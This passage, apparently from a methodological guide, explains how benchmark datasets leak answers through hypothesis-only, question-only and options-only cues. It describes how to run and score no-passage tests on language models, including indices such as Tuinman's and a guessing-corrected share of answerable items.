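The gain over the majority class is largest for SNLI, at almost 35 points, which fits the explanation based on the writing task. MultiNLI's gain is smaller, at 20 points, and Poliak and colleagues suggest that its wider range of genres may be part of the reason.

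Automatic methods also leave cues. The word swaps in FN+ often produced bad grammar, and the network seems to have learned that an ungrammatical sentence was probably not entailed. Poliak and colleagues checked 50 hypotheses that the network had correctly labelled as entailed and 50 that it had correctly labelled as not entailed. They found that 88% of the entailed hypotheses were grammatical, compared with 20% of those not entailed.

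In SPR, the hypotheses claim, for example, that some experts or a campaign were sentient, which anyone can judge without a premise. The network saw only the hypotheses and scored 86.6%, beating the best published result for systems that had both sentences, 80.6%. Judging such claims without a premise is closer to using general knowledge than to exploiting an artifact. Poliak and colleagues accept that it is "not strictly wrong" as language understanding, but it is not inference from a premise.

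On SICK, MPE, ADD-1 and DPR, the network did not beat the majority-class baseline because it gave every hypothesis the most common label. This result doesn't show that the datasets are sound, since they are also the four smallest, and a network trained on 10,000 examples or fewer may not learn the cues they contain.

DPR gives a specific reason for doubt. One premise is "People raise dogs because they are obedient", and the hypothesis replaces "they" with "dogs". Anyone who knows about dogs could tell that this reading is right without seeing the premise, and so could any current language model. The 2018 network scored 50.0% because it lacked that knowledge. The evidence for MPE is better because its words are spread fairly evenly over the three labels, but a more capable model might still find cues in the hypotheses.

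### Reading tests without the question or the passage

Researchers can withhold either the passage or the question in a reading dataset. They often call a model's score without the passage a question-only baseline. Withholding the question shows whether the model relies on it or just picks out a word that looks like an answer.

In *How Much Reading Does Reading Comprehension Require?*, Kaushik and Lipton (2018) tested passage-only and question-only versions of models on five datasets popular at the time. They scrambled the data without changing the models' designs. For the passage-only version, they assigned questions to passages at random. For the question-only version, they randomised the passages, and where a model had to choose its answer from the passage, they scattered the possible answers among random words.

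Three of the datasets did badly:

- bAbI is a set of 20 simple tasks with questions generated from templates. On 14 of them, a model with no usable question got more than half of the answers right. On one task a model with only the question got 91%, when the full score was 93%.
- The Children's Book Test shows 20 sentences from a story and asks for a word missing from the 21st, with ten options. When the missing word was a verb or a preposition, one model did slightly better without the story (55.7% and 56.9%) than with it (52.5% and 55.2%).
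- Who-did-What asks for a name missing from a news report, with 3.5 options on average. A model that had the passage but not the question got 52.2%, against 67.0% with both.

The result for prepositions is not very surprising, because the grammar of a sentence often settles which preposition is missing. The story did help with missing names and common nouns. The better of the two models got 74.9% of the names right with both the story and the question, and 50.6% with the question alone, which is five times the chance level. The result for Who-did-What is more worrying, because its makers had already removed questions that could be answered by simple rules, such as always choosing the most frequent name. Kaushik and Lipton suspect that the models had memorised facts about particular people.

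On the other two datasets, the model did much worse when either the passage or the question was removed. One, built from CNN news stories, also has missing names to fill in, but its makers had anonymised every person and place. The model scored 77.8% with both the passage and the question, 25.6% without the passage and 38.3% without the question. On SQuAD, a set of more than 100,000 questions about paragraphs from articles, the model answers by marking a run of words in the paragraph. Its score, which gives part credit for partly correct answers, was 79.1% with both, 14.8% without the question and 4.0% without the passage. Kaushik and Lipton call SQuAD "an unusually carefully-designed and challenging" task.

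That praise now looks too generous. One SQuAD question asks to whom the Virgin Mary allegedly appeared in Lourdes in 1858, and many Catholics could answer it without the paragraph. The model that scored 4.0% could only copy words from the gibberish it was given, so it could not answer "Saint Bernadette" from memory. A current language model can do that easily. The 4.0% score shows only that the models of 2018 could answer few SQuAD questions without the passage.

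### Removing words, sentences and whole passages

In *Assessing the Benchmarking Capacity of Machine Reading Comprehension Datasets*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2019) tested reading skills separately. They trained a large version of BERT on ten datasets and then damaged the input in 12 ways, each meant to make one skill useless. They argue that if even one model still answers a question after the damage, the question does not require that skill, barring a lucky guess. A model's failure doesn't show that the question requires the skill, because another model might succeed. The same reasoning applies to the DPR and SQuAD results.

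Damaging the passage lowered BERT's scores surprisingly little. On average, BERT kept 89.2% of its original score when function words such as "the" and "of" were removed, 78.5% when the words inside each sentence were shuffled, and 95.4% when the order of the sentences was shuffled.

These questions may still need their passages. In the Marram Point example, the word "footbridge" would still be there however the passage's words were shuffled, and someone who matched it to an answer option would get the warden item right without following the story. A no-passage test would not reveal this weakness, because the person does use the passage, though only as a list of words.

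For the five multiple-choice datasets, Sugawara and colleagues also removed the whole passage, and then the question as well:

| Dataset | Full score | No-passage score | Options-only score | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 87.8% | 32.5% | 35.3% | 25% |
| RACE | 68.8% | 41.0% | 34.9% | 25% |
| ARC | 52.7% | 40.3% | 29.9% | 25% |
| MultiRC | 78.0% | 61.7% | 57.2% | 50% |
| SWAG | 85.4% | 71.7% | 62.1% | 25% |

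Scores on MCTest, a set of short children's stories, depended most on the passages. Scores on ARC, a set of school science questions, fell only 12 points without them. Students' scores had shown much the same pattern.

SWAG was the most affected dataset. A model sees a sentence and the beginning of the next one, and must choose the most likely of four endings. BERT got 62.1% from the endings alone. The no-passage score in the table comes from a model trained with the first sentence but tested without it. When Sugawara and colleagues trained BERT without that sentence from the start, it reached 74.9%, not far below its score of 85.4% with the sentence or the human score of 88.0%.

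The likely cause is the wrong endings, which were written by a language model trained on the same collection of books as BERT. Sugawara and colleagues suspect that this gave BERT an unfair advantage, presumably by helping it recognise the other model's style. SWAG's makers had used adversarial filtering to remove wrong endings that a classifier could easily spot, but they did so before BERT existed.

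People may not notice such cues. The researchers took 20 RACE questions that BERT had answered correctly and scrambled all the words in their passages. They judged that a person could still answer 30% of the questions, while BERT answered 75%. The sample is tiny, but it suggests that a benchmark's makers can't find all its weak questions by testing them on colleagues.

### What changed, and what didn't

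These studies gave dataset makers an easy test and a reason to run it. Poliak and colleagues asked researchers to compare every new inference model with a version given only the hypothesis. Kaushik and Lipton wanted papers that introduce reading datasets, and later papers that claim improvements, to report scores without the question and scores without the passage. They doubted that publishing incentives would encourage this, since a paper introducing a dataset may be more likely to be accepted if it leaves out results that make the dataset look easy.

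Gururangan and colleagues also released "hard" test sets containing the items their classifier got wrong without the premise. The official page for the SNLI dataset, Stanford NLP Group's *The Stanford Natural Language Inference (SNLI) Corpus*, now offers the hard SNLI items for download. But its table of published results, which runs to 2021 and a top score of 93.1%, lists accuracy only on the full test set, so readers can't use it to compare models on the hard items.

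The page also still distributes version 1.0 of the corpus, which would have been hard to repair. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction containing "no" would leave the word mostly in entailed and neutral hypotheses, making it a cue for those labels. Many of the easy items also involve valid inferences that a model ought to learn, such as that a dog is an animal.

Researchers have continued to use the datasets despite their flaws. *Lost in Inference* (2024) tested six models from the Llama and Mistral families on several inference benchmarks and found that most of the benchmarks, including MultiNLI, were still useful for distinguishing better models from worse ones. *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) reports accuracy on MultiNLI and on HANS, a separate test in which a hypothesis can share most of its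 words with the premise without following from it.

Other recent work uses the datasets because of their flaws. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, had a language model read unlabelled MultiNLI examples and propose surface patterns as short programs. They ran the programs on thousands of examples and kept ten patterns that reliably occurred with one label. These included negation in contradictions, the length of neutral hypotheses and, for entailment, words shared with the premise, all of which researchers had known about since 2018. Finding them was a useful check, since a method that missed known artifacts could hardly be trusted on a new dataset. When they then trained BERT to rely less on the patterns, the best method raised its accuracy on HANS by 12.58 points, to about 65%, and lowered its accuracy on MultiNLI only slightly.

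Mathew (2026), in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference*, trained a model on SNLI while giving less weight to examples on which a hypothesis-only model was confident. Accuracy barely changed, from 89.3% to 89.1%, and the model's agreement with the hypothesis-only model fell from 49.85% to 45%. This drop is modest and hard to interpret because Mathew gives the hypothesis-only model's own accuracy as 57.7% in one place and 45.8% in another. The steady accuracy is not much reassurance either, since SNLI's test items contain the same artifacts as its training items, and a model can still score well by using them.

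## Running a no-passage test

In 2018, researchers had to train a classifier to find out how many inference items a program could label from the hypothesis alone. An evaluator can now ask a language model a benchmark's questions directly, once with the passages and once without, and compare the scores. Some of the choices below can shift the result by tens of points.

### What to remove

*Are Multimodal Benchmarks Really Useful?* (2026) puts each item to the models in four forms:

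| The model gets | A score above chance means |
|---|---|
| Passage, question and options | This is the full score, for comparison |
| Question and options | Some items don't need the passage |
| Options only | The options contain cues |
| Passage and options | The model can pick out a likely answer without knowing the question |

The options-only run helps explain a high no-passage score. Suppose a model gets 50% without the passages on a four-option test. If it also gets 48% from the options alone, the writers probably need better distractors. If it gets only 26% from the options, the questions give clues to the answers or the model can answer them from general knowledge.

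Withholding only the question makes little sense for open-ended items, because nobody could tell what answer is expected without it. *Jako Tako or Fluent?* (2026), a Polish benchmark of questions about images, does this for its open-ended items by showing the model only the image.

Removing a passage can leave some of its content available to the model. Videos often have subtitles, so Zhang, Hwang and colleagues (2026) withheld those too in *Watch Before You Answer*. An image's file name may describe what the image shows. Web search also has to be off, or the model may find the contract or news report that the question came from.

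Some researchers replace the passage instead of removing it. Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026) did this with images in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, substituting a black image, a different image of the same kind or an image from another field. This tests whether a model detects the mismatch. Before any special training, the models answered as if the image were the right one in 45% to 88% of cases, depending on the model. Leaving the passage out is simpler for a no-passage score, because a wrong passage can lead the model to a wrong answer.

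### Which models to ask

The score depends heavily on the model. Zhang and colleagues gave seven models questions from Video-MMMU, a test of expert-level understanding of videos, without the videos. GPT-5 mini got 37.9% and Gemini 3.1 Pro got 61.1%, while guessing would give 9.8%. An evaluator who had tested only GPT-5 mini would have missed much of the problem. It makes sense to run the test on every model whose full score will appear in the results, and also on one of the strongest models available, because its score gives the best idea of how the next generation will do.

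Filters go out of date for the same reason. MMMU-Pro is a set of college-level questions with images, filtered to remove those that text-only models could answer. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.1 later got 829 of the remaining 1,730 questions (48%) right without the images.

A weak model's failure to answer a question without the passage is little evidence that the question requires it. Zhang and colleagues selected training questions that GPT-5 mini got wrong without the image or video, and were reassured that a smaller model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, also failed on 85% of them. But small models usually fail where larger ones have failed, so a stronger model would have been a harder check.

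Combining several models' results also changes the chance level. Ahmed and colleagues report that at least one of five models was right without the image on 46.1% of their questions. This figure should not be read as a no-passage score, because if five models guessed independently on four-option items, at least one would be right 76% of the time.

### What the prompt says

Researchers word the prompt in at least four ways:

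- They leave it unchanged, so that it still refers to a passage that isn't there.
- They tell the model that the passage is missing and ask for a guess.
- They remove every reference to the passage, as in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do* (2026).
- They tell the model not to guess if it lacks information, as in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026).

Asadi and colleagues compared two ways of running the test without images, using GPT-5.1 on MMMU-Pro and two medical and scientific benchmarks, MedXpertQA-MM and MicroVQA. In one condition they removed the images and changed nothing else, so the prompt still included an instruction to answer from, for example, the microscopy image. In the other they told the model that the image had been removed and asked for its best guess with a reason. GPT-5.1 scored lower on all three benchmarks when told that the image was missing. On MMMU-Pro, it did better with the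 unchanged prompt in 23 of 30 subjects, worse in five and equally well in two.

Asadi and colleagues think a model uses hidden patterns in the benchmark when it answers as though it had the image, but not when it deliberately guesses. They accept that this is an inference. The comparison covers only one model. The second prompt also asked for a reason and contradicted an earlier instruction, and either difference may have lowered accuracy somewhat.

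A no-passage test should measure how much a model can get right without the passage, and a prompt that makes the model cautious gives too low a figure. The safest course is to run the test both with and without asking for a guess, report both scores, and treat the higher one as the result. Many evaluators only ask for a guess. In *Video-Index*, an audit of 115 video benchmarks, Song, Xu and colleagues (2026) told their models that they were answering "WITHOUT seeing the video" and should pick the likeliest option, so their no-video scores may be somewhat low.

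The prompt should also leave out the benchmark's name. Asadi and colleagues found that naming it raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy without images on both MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. They suspect the model had learned the benchmarks' patterns, and perhaps some of their items, from its training data. Running the test with and without the name is therefore an easy check for contamination.

Four leading models of late 2025 were tested on six benchmarks with unchanged prompts, which named the benchmarks. Without the images, the models kept 70–80% of their full accuracy on average, and the averages for single benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%. These ratios include lucky guesses, which can make a large difference. In *Same Reward, Different Skills* (2026), correcting for chance lowered the ratio from 0.83 to 0.27 on one benchmark and from 0.85 to 0.66 on another. One of the six benchmarks, VQA-RAD,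 consists entirely of yes/no questions, so a model that scores 75% with the images would keep two thirds of that accuracy by guessing at random.

### Separate calls and repeated runs

Each item should go to the model in a separate call, with no other items in the context. Students can reconstruct a missing passage from a set of questions about it, and a model that sees ten questions about one contract can do the same. Song and colleagues even separated the options-only and no-video versions of the same item, because a model that had just read the question would no longer be answering from the options alone.

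One run is not enough to show which items a model can answer without the passage. On 300 four-option items, a blind guesser gets about 75 right in a single run but only about five right three times in a row. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* has 522 questions about things that an image or video implies but doesn't show. GPT-6 Astra tried every question three times without the image or video and averaged 6.6%, against 53.6% with it. It got 67 questions right at least once, but only four of them all three times. This matters when deleting weak items, as Asadi and colleagues do with a filter called B-Clean, because relying on a single run will also remove many sound items that the model got right by luck.

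The options should appear in a different order on each run, because a model's answer can depend on an option's position. An option like "all of the above" has to stay last. When Song and colleagues tried eight orders, a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, changed its answer on 37% of the items in a typical benchmark, even though it had the video. Zhang and colleagues found 97% agreement between orders with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so stronger models may need fewer runs.

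Shuffling the options doesn't help when a model is biased toward the content of an option rather than its position. For example, a model might choose the fog every time it is asked about the warden at Marram Point. If the fog happened to be the right answer, this bias would look like knowledge.

### Refusals and unusable answers

A model may refuse to answer without the passage, so the evaluator has to decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 600 of 1,000 four-option items and gets 200 of the other 400 right.

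- If refusals count as wrong, it scores 20%, which is worse than guessing.
- If they drop out, it scores 50%.
- If each refusal earns a quarter of a point, the average for a blind guess, it scores 35%.

The third figure is the most sensible, but none of them shows what the model would have done if it had tried to answer. It is better to prevent refusals by requiring exactly one option letter, and to report how many remain, which may not be many. In *Science Edge Evaluation* (2026), 28 models answered 1,116 science questions with the images removed, and only 9.2% of the replies pointed out that necessary image evidence was missing.

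The 6.6% score in *Humanity's Sixth Sense* is hard to interpret because it is low partly due to an instruction not to guess. Some of the questions have only two plausible answers, such as whether a boat passed in front or behind, and a model that had to choose would get about half of those right.

Answers in the wrong format cause the same problem. *Beyond Correct Answers* (2026) uses pairs of images with the same question and opposite answers, so a model that always gives the same valid answer to a question without the image scores exactly 50%. In the basic version of the task, GPT-4o gave no valid answers without the images, and it scored 65.62 points higher with them. If it had picked A or B each time, the difference would have been about 16 points.

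### How many items

For a random sample of items, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the score as a proportion and n is the number of items. For a score of 50%, the margin is 5.7 points with 300 items and 3.1 points with 1,000. For a score of 25%, the margins are 4.9 and 2.7 points. A sample of 300, which is what Song and colleagues took from each benchmark, is therefore enough to tell 35% from a chance level of 25%, but not enough to tell 28% from it. Repeating the runs reduces the luck in the model's guesses, but the sample still contains only 300 items.

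The formula assumes that items are independent, but in benchmarks they often aren't. An evaluator learns less from 30 passages with ten questions each than from 300 passages with one question each. Song and colleagues estimate that 200 items from a typical video benchmark are about as varied as 32 completely distinct ones. Their estimate measures variety and doesn't translate directly into a margin of error, but it suggests that the real margin can be much wider than the formula gives. Evaluators should remove near-copies and, where they can, add more passages rather than more questions per passage.

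Evaluators should also calculate the chance level from the items themselves. Song and colleagues found that most items in the ST-Evidence benchmark had two options, although they were listed as having five. Guessing would get 47.5% of the items right, which would look like a serious flaw if chance were assumed to be 20%.

The score a model must beat can rise further when some answers are correct more often than others. *SAW-BENCH* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives two chance levels for its 2,071 questions about videos filmed with smart glasses: 27.5% for random guessing and 29.6% for always choosing the most frequent answer. GPT-5.2 scored 31.3% without the videos. The margin of error is about two points, so this is better than random guessing but not clearly better than always choosing the most frequent answer.

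### Comparing the same items

Both runs must use the same model, settings and items so that the evaluator can compare them item by item. Suppose a model gets 180 of 300 items right (60%) with the passages and 162 (54%) without them. Each score has a margin of error of more than five points, so the difference looks like noise.

It may not be. McNemar's test, which Song and colleagues use, ignores the items on which the two runs agree. It counts those that the model got right only with the passage (b) and those that it got right only without it (c), and calculates

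(b − c)² / (b + c)

If the passages made no difference, a result above 3.84 would come up less than 5% of the time. If b is 24 and c is 6, the result is 10.8, so the passages almost certainly helped. If b is 90 and c is 72, the two scores are the same as before, but the result is only 2.0, so the difference could easily be luck. When b and c add up to fewer than 25, Song and colleagues use an exact version of the test.

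A significant result shows only that the passages helped with some items. In the first case, the model still answered 162 items correctly without them.

### Training a model to exploit the benchmark

A prompted model shows how well existing systems can answer the questions without the passage. It may miss patterns that a model trained on the benchmark could learn, as classifiers in 2018 learned that the word "sleeping" predicted a contradiction.

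Asadi and colleagues trained a text-only model with 3 billion parameters, tiny by current standards, on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large set of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. The model never received an X-ray, yet on a held-out test it beat all the frontier models they compared it with and beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. The researchers chose a base model released about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test.

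The small model's score shows that the text of ReXVQA's questions and options often reveals the answer, so a high score on the benchmark is poor evidence of an ability to read X-rays. The score doesn't show that the model had better knowledge of chest X-rays than the radiologists, because it was trained on 100,000 questions from the same source, an advantage the radiologists lacked.

Most benchmarks have no training set, so Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, split the test into five parts. They train a text-only model, Qwen2-7B, on the questions, options and answers of four parts and test it on the fifth. They repeat this until each part has been held out once, so every question is answered by a model that never trained on it. The model's improvement over its score before training shows how much it learned from patterns in the test.

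| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

(The scores average the probability that the model gave to the right option or, for numerical questions, how close its answer came. Brown and colleagues calculated the gains before rounding.)

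The two benchmarks with the largest gains use questions built from templates. More than half of the answers to VSI-Bench's counting questions are "2". In CV-Bench's questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the correct answer in 60 of the 64 questions that mention them, and a bookcase is the correct answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

A prompted test alone would have missed this. On VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions the untrained model scored 25.5, about the same as on MMStar, whose makers had chosen questions that need the image. Training added 13.6 points on VSI-Bench but only 5.4 on MMStar. MMMU, the benchmark MMMU-Pro was built from, shows the opposite pattern. Training added nothing, yet GPT-4o got 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions right without the images, mostly, it seems, from what it already knew. An evaluator who has the resources for both tests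 should run both. Brown and colleagues ran the trained version on VSI-Bench's 5,130 questions in about 36 minutes on one GPU.

Honest developers don't train on the test, but they do train on similar data, so such patterns can still inflate scores. Brown and colleagues trained a video model on 10,000 new questions made with VSI-Bench's templates, and its score rose by 20.4 points with the videos and by 18.8 points without them. Most of the model's apparent improvement at understanding videos could have come from learning the usual answers.

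The measured gain depends on how the answers are scored and how the questions are split. Before training, the model often began its CV-Bench answers with a word instead of an option letter. Brown and colleagues gave those answers the score for a random guess. Marking them wrong would have raised the gain from 13.1 points to 18.4, but part of that gain would have come from learning the answer format. Questions about the same scene can also end up in both the training and test sets. Keeping each scene's questions in the same set lowered the gain on VSI-Bench only slightly, from 17.9 to 17.0. A small gain doesn't show that a benchmark is free of this flaw, since a stronger model might learn more from the same questions.

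### Can a model stand in for a human reader?

*Increasing the Routine Feasibility of Passage Independence Checks for Multiple Choice Tests* calls hiding the PIRLS passages from language models a "crude AI-equivalent" of a trial with pupils. The method is crude because a model knows far more than a ten-year-old, so its right answers don't show that a child could answer without the passage. The model may also have seen an item online, if anyone has published it.

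In a no-passage test, a model's failures are more useful than its successes. If several strong models do no better than chance on an item over repeated runs, few children are likely to know the answer already. A publisher could accept those items and try only the doubtful ones on pupils, without the passages, to decide which to keep. This would save much of the cost.

Other attempts to replace test takers with models give reasons for caution. Buhl (2025), in *The answer may vary*, tested whether models could predict how hard 60 multiple-choice items were and how well each item separated strong test takers from weak ones. The models' response patterns cast doubt on using them for this purpose, Buhl concluded. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses* (2025) proposes the reasonable standard that a model's answers should match the item statistics from human test takers. For a no-passage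 test, those statistics would have to come from people who did not have the passage, and publishers rarely collect them.

*Automatic Generation and Evaluation of Reading Comprehension Test Items* (2024) used both people and models to evaluate German reading items, with a measure based on how easily a reader can guess the answer without the text and find it with the text. A publisher could test a modest sample of items with both to see how closely the model's judgements match those of the intended readers before relying on the model for the remaining items.

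### How the test goes wrong

- Part of the passage is still there. The saved prompts contain subtitles, a caption or a telling file name, or the model's replies cite a web page.
- Refusals or format errors drag the score down. It falls well below chance, as when a model got 8.1% without the videos on Artifact-Bench, where guessing would give 36.3%. Song and colleagues check for format faults whenever a score is at least ten points below chance.
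- The prompt makes the model cautious. The score rises when the evaluator stops mentioning that the passage is missing.
- The model is too weak. A newer or larger one scores much higher without the passages.
- The model remembers the benchmark. Its score rises when the prompt names it, or it completes an item from the first few words.
- Items give each other away. The score drops when each item goes in a separate call.
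- The model favours a position. It chooses one letter far more often than the others, and its score changes when the options move.
- Luck makes sound items look weak. The items that the model gets right differ from one run to the next.
- The chance level is wrong. The number of options in the items doesn't match the benchmark's description, or one answer is right much more often than the rest.
- The sample is smaller than it looks. The score shifts noticeably when the evaluator removes near-copies or leaves out a few passages.
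- A trained model has learned the format or the scenes. Its gain shrinks when invalid answers get credit for a guess, or when all the questions about a passage stay in the same part of the split.

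## Measuring how much a question depends on its passage

Suppose a model gets 80% of a four-option test right with the passages and 55% without them. The passages helped, but many of the questions didn't need them, and the two scores alone don't show how many. Researchers have several formulas for working this out. Because the formulas measure different things, their results for this model are as far apart as −0.30 and 0.69.

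### Indices from reading tests

Pyrczak's index, as Liang quotes it, compares an item's no-passage score with chance:

I = Pe − Pm

Pe is the proportion of people who would get the item right by guessing, and Pm is the proportion who get it right without the passage. If 55% of people get a four-option item right without the passage, I is 0.25 − 0.55, or −0.30. An item that nobody can answer without its passage scores about zero, and items that more people can answer without it score further below zero. The index doesn't measure how well people do with the passage, so an item that 55% get right without it scores −0.30 whether 55% or 95% get it right with it.

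Tuinman's passage dependence index includes both scores:

PDI = 1 − dpo / dpi

Here dpo is the proportion of test takers who answer the item correctly without the passage, and dpi is the proportion who answer it correctly with the passage. If dpo is 55% and dpi is 80%, the index is 0.31. A higher index means the item depends more on the passage. On the Michigan test for learners of English, the two items with very low values had indices of 0.28 and 0.31, so this item would have been among the worst on that test.

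Tuinman's index doesn't correct for lucky guesses. If 25% of people get a four-option item right without the passage and 80% get it right with the passage, the index is only 0.69, even though people without the passage did no better than chance. If everyone with the passage got it right, the index would still be only 0.75, or 0.50 for a yes/no item guessed at chance. Hard items also score low, as they did in Scherich and Hanna's field test. An item that rises from 25% correct without the passage to 30% with it scores 0.17, the same as one that rises from 80% to 96%.

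The figure for a single item is very rough unless many people take the test. Connor and Read had 30 people in each group, so sampling error alone could put an item with a true value of 0.31 anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.57.

The choice of index makes little difference when ranking the items on one test. In *The Relationship of Passage Independent and Passage Dependent Test Items*, Hastings (1983) ranked the 60 items of a school achievement test by Pyrczak's index, Tuinman's index, Hanna and Oaster's CDI and a fourth index developed for the study. The rankings were so similar that Hastings used Pyrczak's, the simplest, for most of the analysis. Liang reports that Pyrczak's and Tuinman's indices correlated at 0.95 across 20 of the Michigan items, which is fairly unsurprising because both depend heavily on the no-passage score. The choice matters much more when comparing tests or models, where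 the number of options and the full scores can differ widely.

### Differences and ratios

The plain difference between the two scores is 25 points. *Passage Dependent Summary Cloze* (MacKenzie, 1981) used differences like this to compare three ways of choosing which words to blank out of a story summary. Of the 184 sixth-graders tested, some had read the story and the rest an unrelated one. The difference is a fairly good measure there, because pupils who have to write in a missing word rarely get it right by chance.

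The gain in score from adding the passages works less well as a measure for multiple-choice tests. On a test with four options per question, a model that goes from 25% without the passages to 50% with them gains 25 points, as does one that goes from 75% to 100%. The first model was only guessing without the passages, so the test looks sound and the model reads poorly. The second probably knew two thirds of the answers already, guessed a quarter of the rest correctly, and read well enough to answer every question once it had the passages.

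The ratio of the no-passage score to the full score is 0.55 / 0.80, or 0.69. This is the kind of figure behind Asadi and colleagues' finding that models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. It is simply one minus Tuinman's index, so it has the same faults. A flawless test, with a no-passage score of 25%, would still show a ratio of 0.31. (With these particular scores, the ratio and Tuinman's index happen to swap values when the no-passage score falls to chance.)

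MacKenzie describes Tuinman's results as ratios. On three of the five reading tests, pupils without the passages scored up to 70% of what pupils with the passages scored, and on the other two, up to 61%. These ratios make the problem look slightly worse than it is because they include correct guesses. If pupils with the passages got 75% right, blind guessing alone would produce a ratio of 33%.

The obvious repair is to subtract chance from both scores:

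(0.55 − 0.25) / (0.80 − 0.25) = 0.55

So the model keeps a little over half of its above-chance score without the passages. The corrected ratio is zero for a test with no questions that can be answered without the passage, whatever the number of options. But the ratio becomes erratic when the full score is close to chance. A model that scores 28% with the passages and 27% without them has a ratio of 0.67, even though it barely beats chance either way.

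### Correcting for guessing

A more useful figure is the share of items that the model can answer without the passage, k. If it guesses at the rest and is right a quarter of the time, then

0.55 = k + 0.25(1 − k)

and k is 0.40. In general,

k = (no-passage score − chance) / (1 − chance)

With the passages, the model presumably still gets those 40 items in every 100 right. Its other 40 right answers must come from the remaining 60 items, so its accuracy on items that need the passage is about 67%, compared with 80% overall.

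Even the 67% includes some lucky guesses. If the model guesses whenever it can't find the answer in the passage, the same correction lowers 67% to about 56%. Out of 100 items, it knew 40 beforehand, guessed at 27 and got about seven of those right, and found the answers to the other 33 in the passages. Those 33 are the only ones that are evidence of reading.

#### When the assumptions fail

This calculation assumes that the model's guesses are random. They often aren't, because a model may be able to rule out some distractors or may find one of them especially attractive. The scores of 80% and 55% are then compatible with quite different values of k:

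| On the items it doesn't know, the model | Guesses that are right | k | Accuracy on the rest, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is drawn to a wrong option | 15% | 47% | 62% |
| Guesses at random | 25% | 40% | 67% |
| Can rule out one distractor | 33% | 32.5% | 70% |
| Can rule out two distractors | 50% | 10% | 78% |

The last row describes a poor test. Without the passage, the model can answer only 10% of the items outright, but it can partly work out the answer to every other item.

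Repeated runs can help tell these cases apart. Suppose the model answers every item four times without the passage, with the options in a new order each time. If it knows 40% of the answers and guesses at random on the rest, it will get about 40% right all four times. If it knows 10% and guesses between two options on the rest, it will get only about 16% right all four times. This check fails if the model has a fixed preference for one option, like the fog at Marram Point.

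The calculation also assumes that a model which can answer an item without the passage still gets it right with the passage. A long or confusing passage can cause a model to answer such an item wrongly, and one model in Kaushik and Lipton's study was slightly better at guessing missing verbs without the story than with it. If the passage made the model in the example miss a tenth of the items it could answer without it, the model would have 36 right answers from those items and 44 from the other 60. Its accuracy on items that need the passage would then be 73%. The value of k would not change, since it depends only on the no-passage score.

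Correcting for guessing also widens the margin of error by a third on a four-option test. With 300 items and a no-passage score of 55%, the margin is 5.6 points for the score and 7.5 points for k.

#### Five tests compared

*Analyzing Multiple-Choice Reading and Listening Comprehension Tests* (Raina, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two systems on five tests. Both were trained on RACE++, the English exams that included the item about Mina's sister, but one was trained with the passages and the other without them. The last three columns are calculated from the two systems' scores using the formulas above.

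| Test | Options | With passages | Without | Ratio | k | Accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RACE++ (English exams) | 4 | 86.8% | 59.1% | 0.68 | 45% | 76% |
| COSMOSQA (everyday situations) | 4 | 73.2% | 52.8% | 0.72 | 37% | 57% |
| ReClor (logical reasoning) | 4 | 48.8% | 38.0% | 0.78 | 17% | 38% |
| DREAM (dialogues) | 3 | 86.0% | 46.1% | 0.54 | 19% | 83% |
| IBM-Debater (speeches) | 2 | 65.0% | 50.0% | 0.77 | 0% | 65% |

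IBM-Debater can't be answered without the speeches, because it asks whether a speaker is for or against a controversial proposal, and the speeches are balanced between the two sides. Its ratio is still almost the highest here, because guessing gets half the items right and the system did poorly even with the transcripts. RACE++ has a lower ratio but by far the largest share of items that the system could answer without reading the passage.

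These values of k depend on the system as well as the test, so they are best read as minimums. When Liusie and colleagues trained a model on ReClor's own questions without the passages, it scored 51.8%, which puts k at 36% instead of 17%.

The value of k also doesn't show how much of the passage an item needs. Raina and colleagues gave their system only part of each passage and found that scores on the written tests rose fairly steadily as it got more. On the speeches, the system scored 64.5% with the first fifth of the transcript and 52.5% with the last fifth. It seems that speakers tend to announce their side at the start. The researchers had also cut the transcripts to about half the average length, so the "first fifth" was only about a tenth of a typical speech. Items that need only the opening sentences would therefore give a k of zero, which could falsely reassure an evaluator who wanted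 to test understanding of whole speeches.

### How many options remain plausible

The formulas above use only right and wrong answers. A model also gives each option a probability, and Liusie and colleagues use these probabilities to measure how many options are still plausible without the passage:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

N = 2^H

H is the entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty, in bits. N is the effective number of options, which is the number of equally likely options that would give the same entropy. For a four-option item, N ranges from one, when the model puts all its probability on one option, to four, when it gives every option the same probability.

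The two Marram Point items can serve as examples, with invented probabilities. Without the passage, a model might assign 94% to "To find food" and 2% to each of the other three options. The entropy is 0.42 bits, so the effective number of options is 1.3. On the warden item, it might assign 40% to the fog and 20% to each of the other three reasons, which gives 1.92 bits, or 3.8 effective options. For the item about Mina's sister, a model that ruled out David and assigned equal probability to the other three names would have exactly three effective options.

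To test whether the measure also applied to people, the researchers asked three graduate students to answer the 100 questions with the lowest entropy and the 100 with the highest, without the passages. The students got 92% of the low-entropy questions right and 32% of the high-entropy ones. The test covered only the extremes, and graduate students know more than most people who take such exams. Still, the model-based measure identified questions that people could answer without reading the passage.

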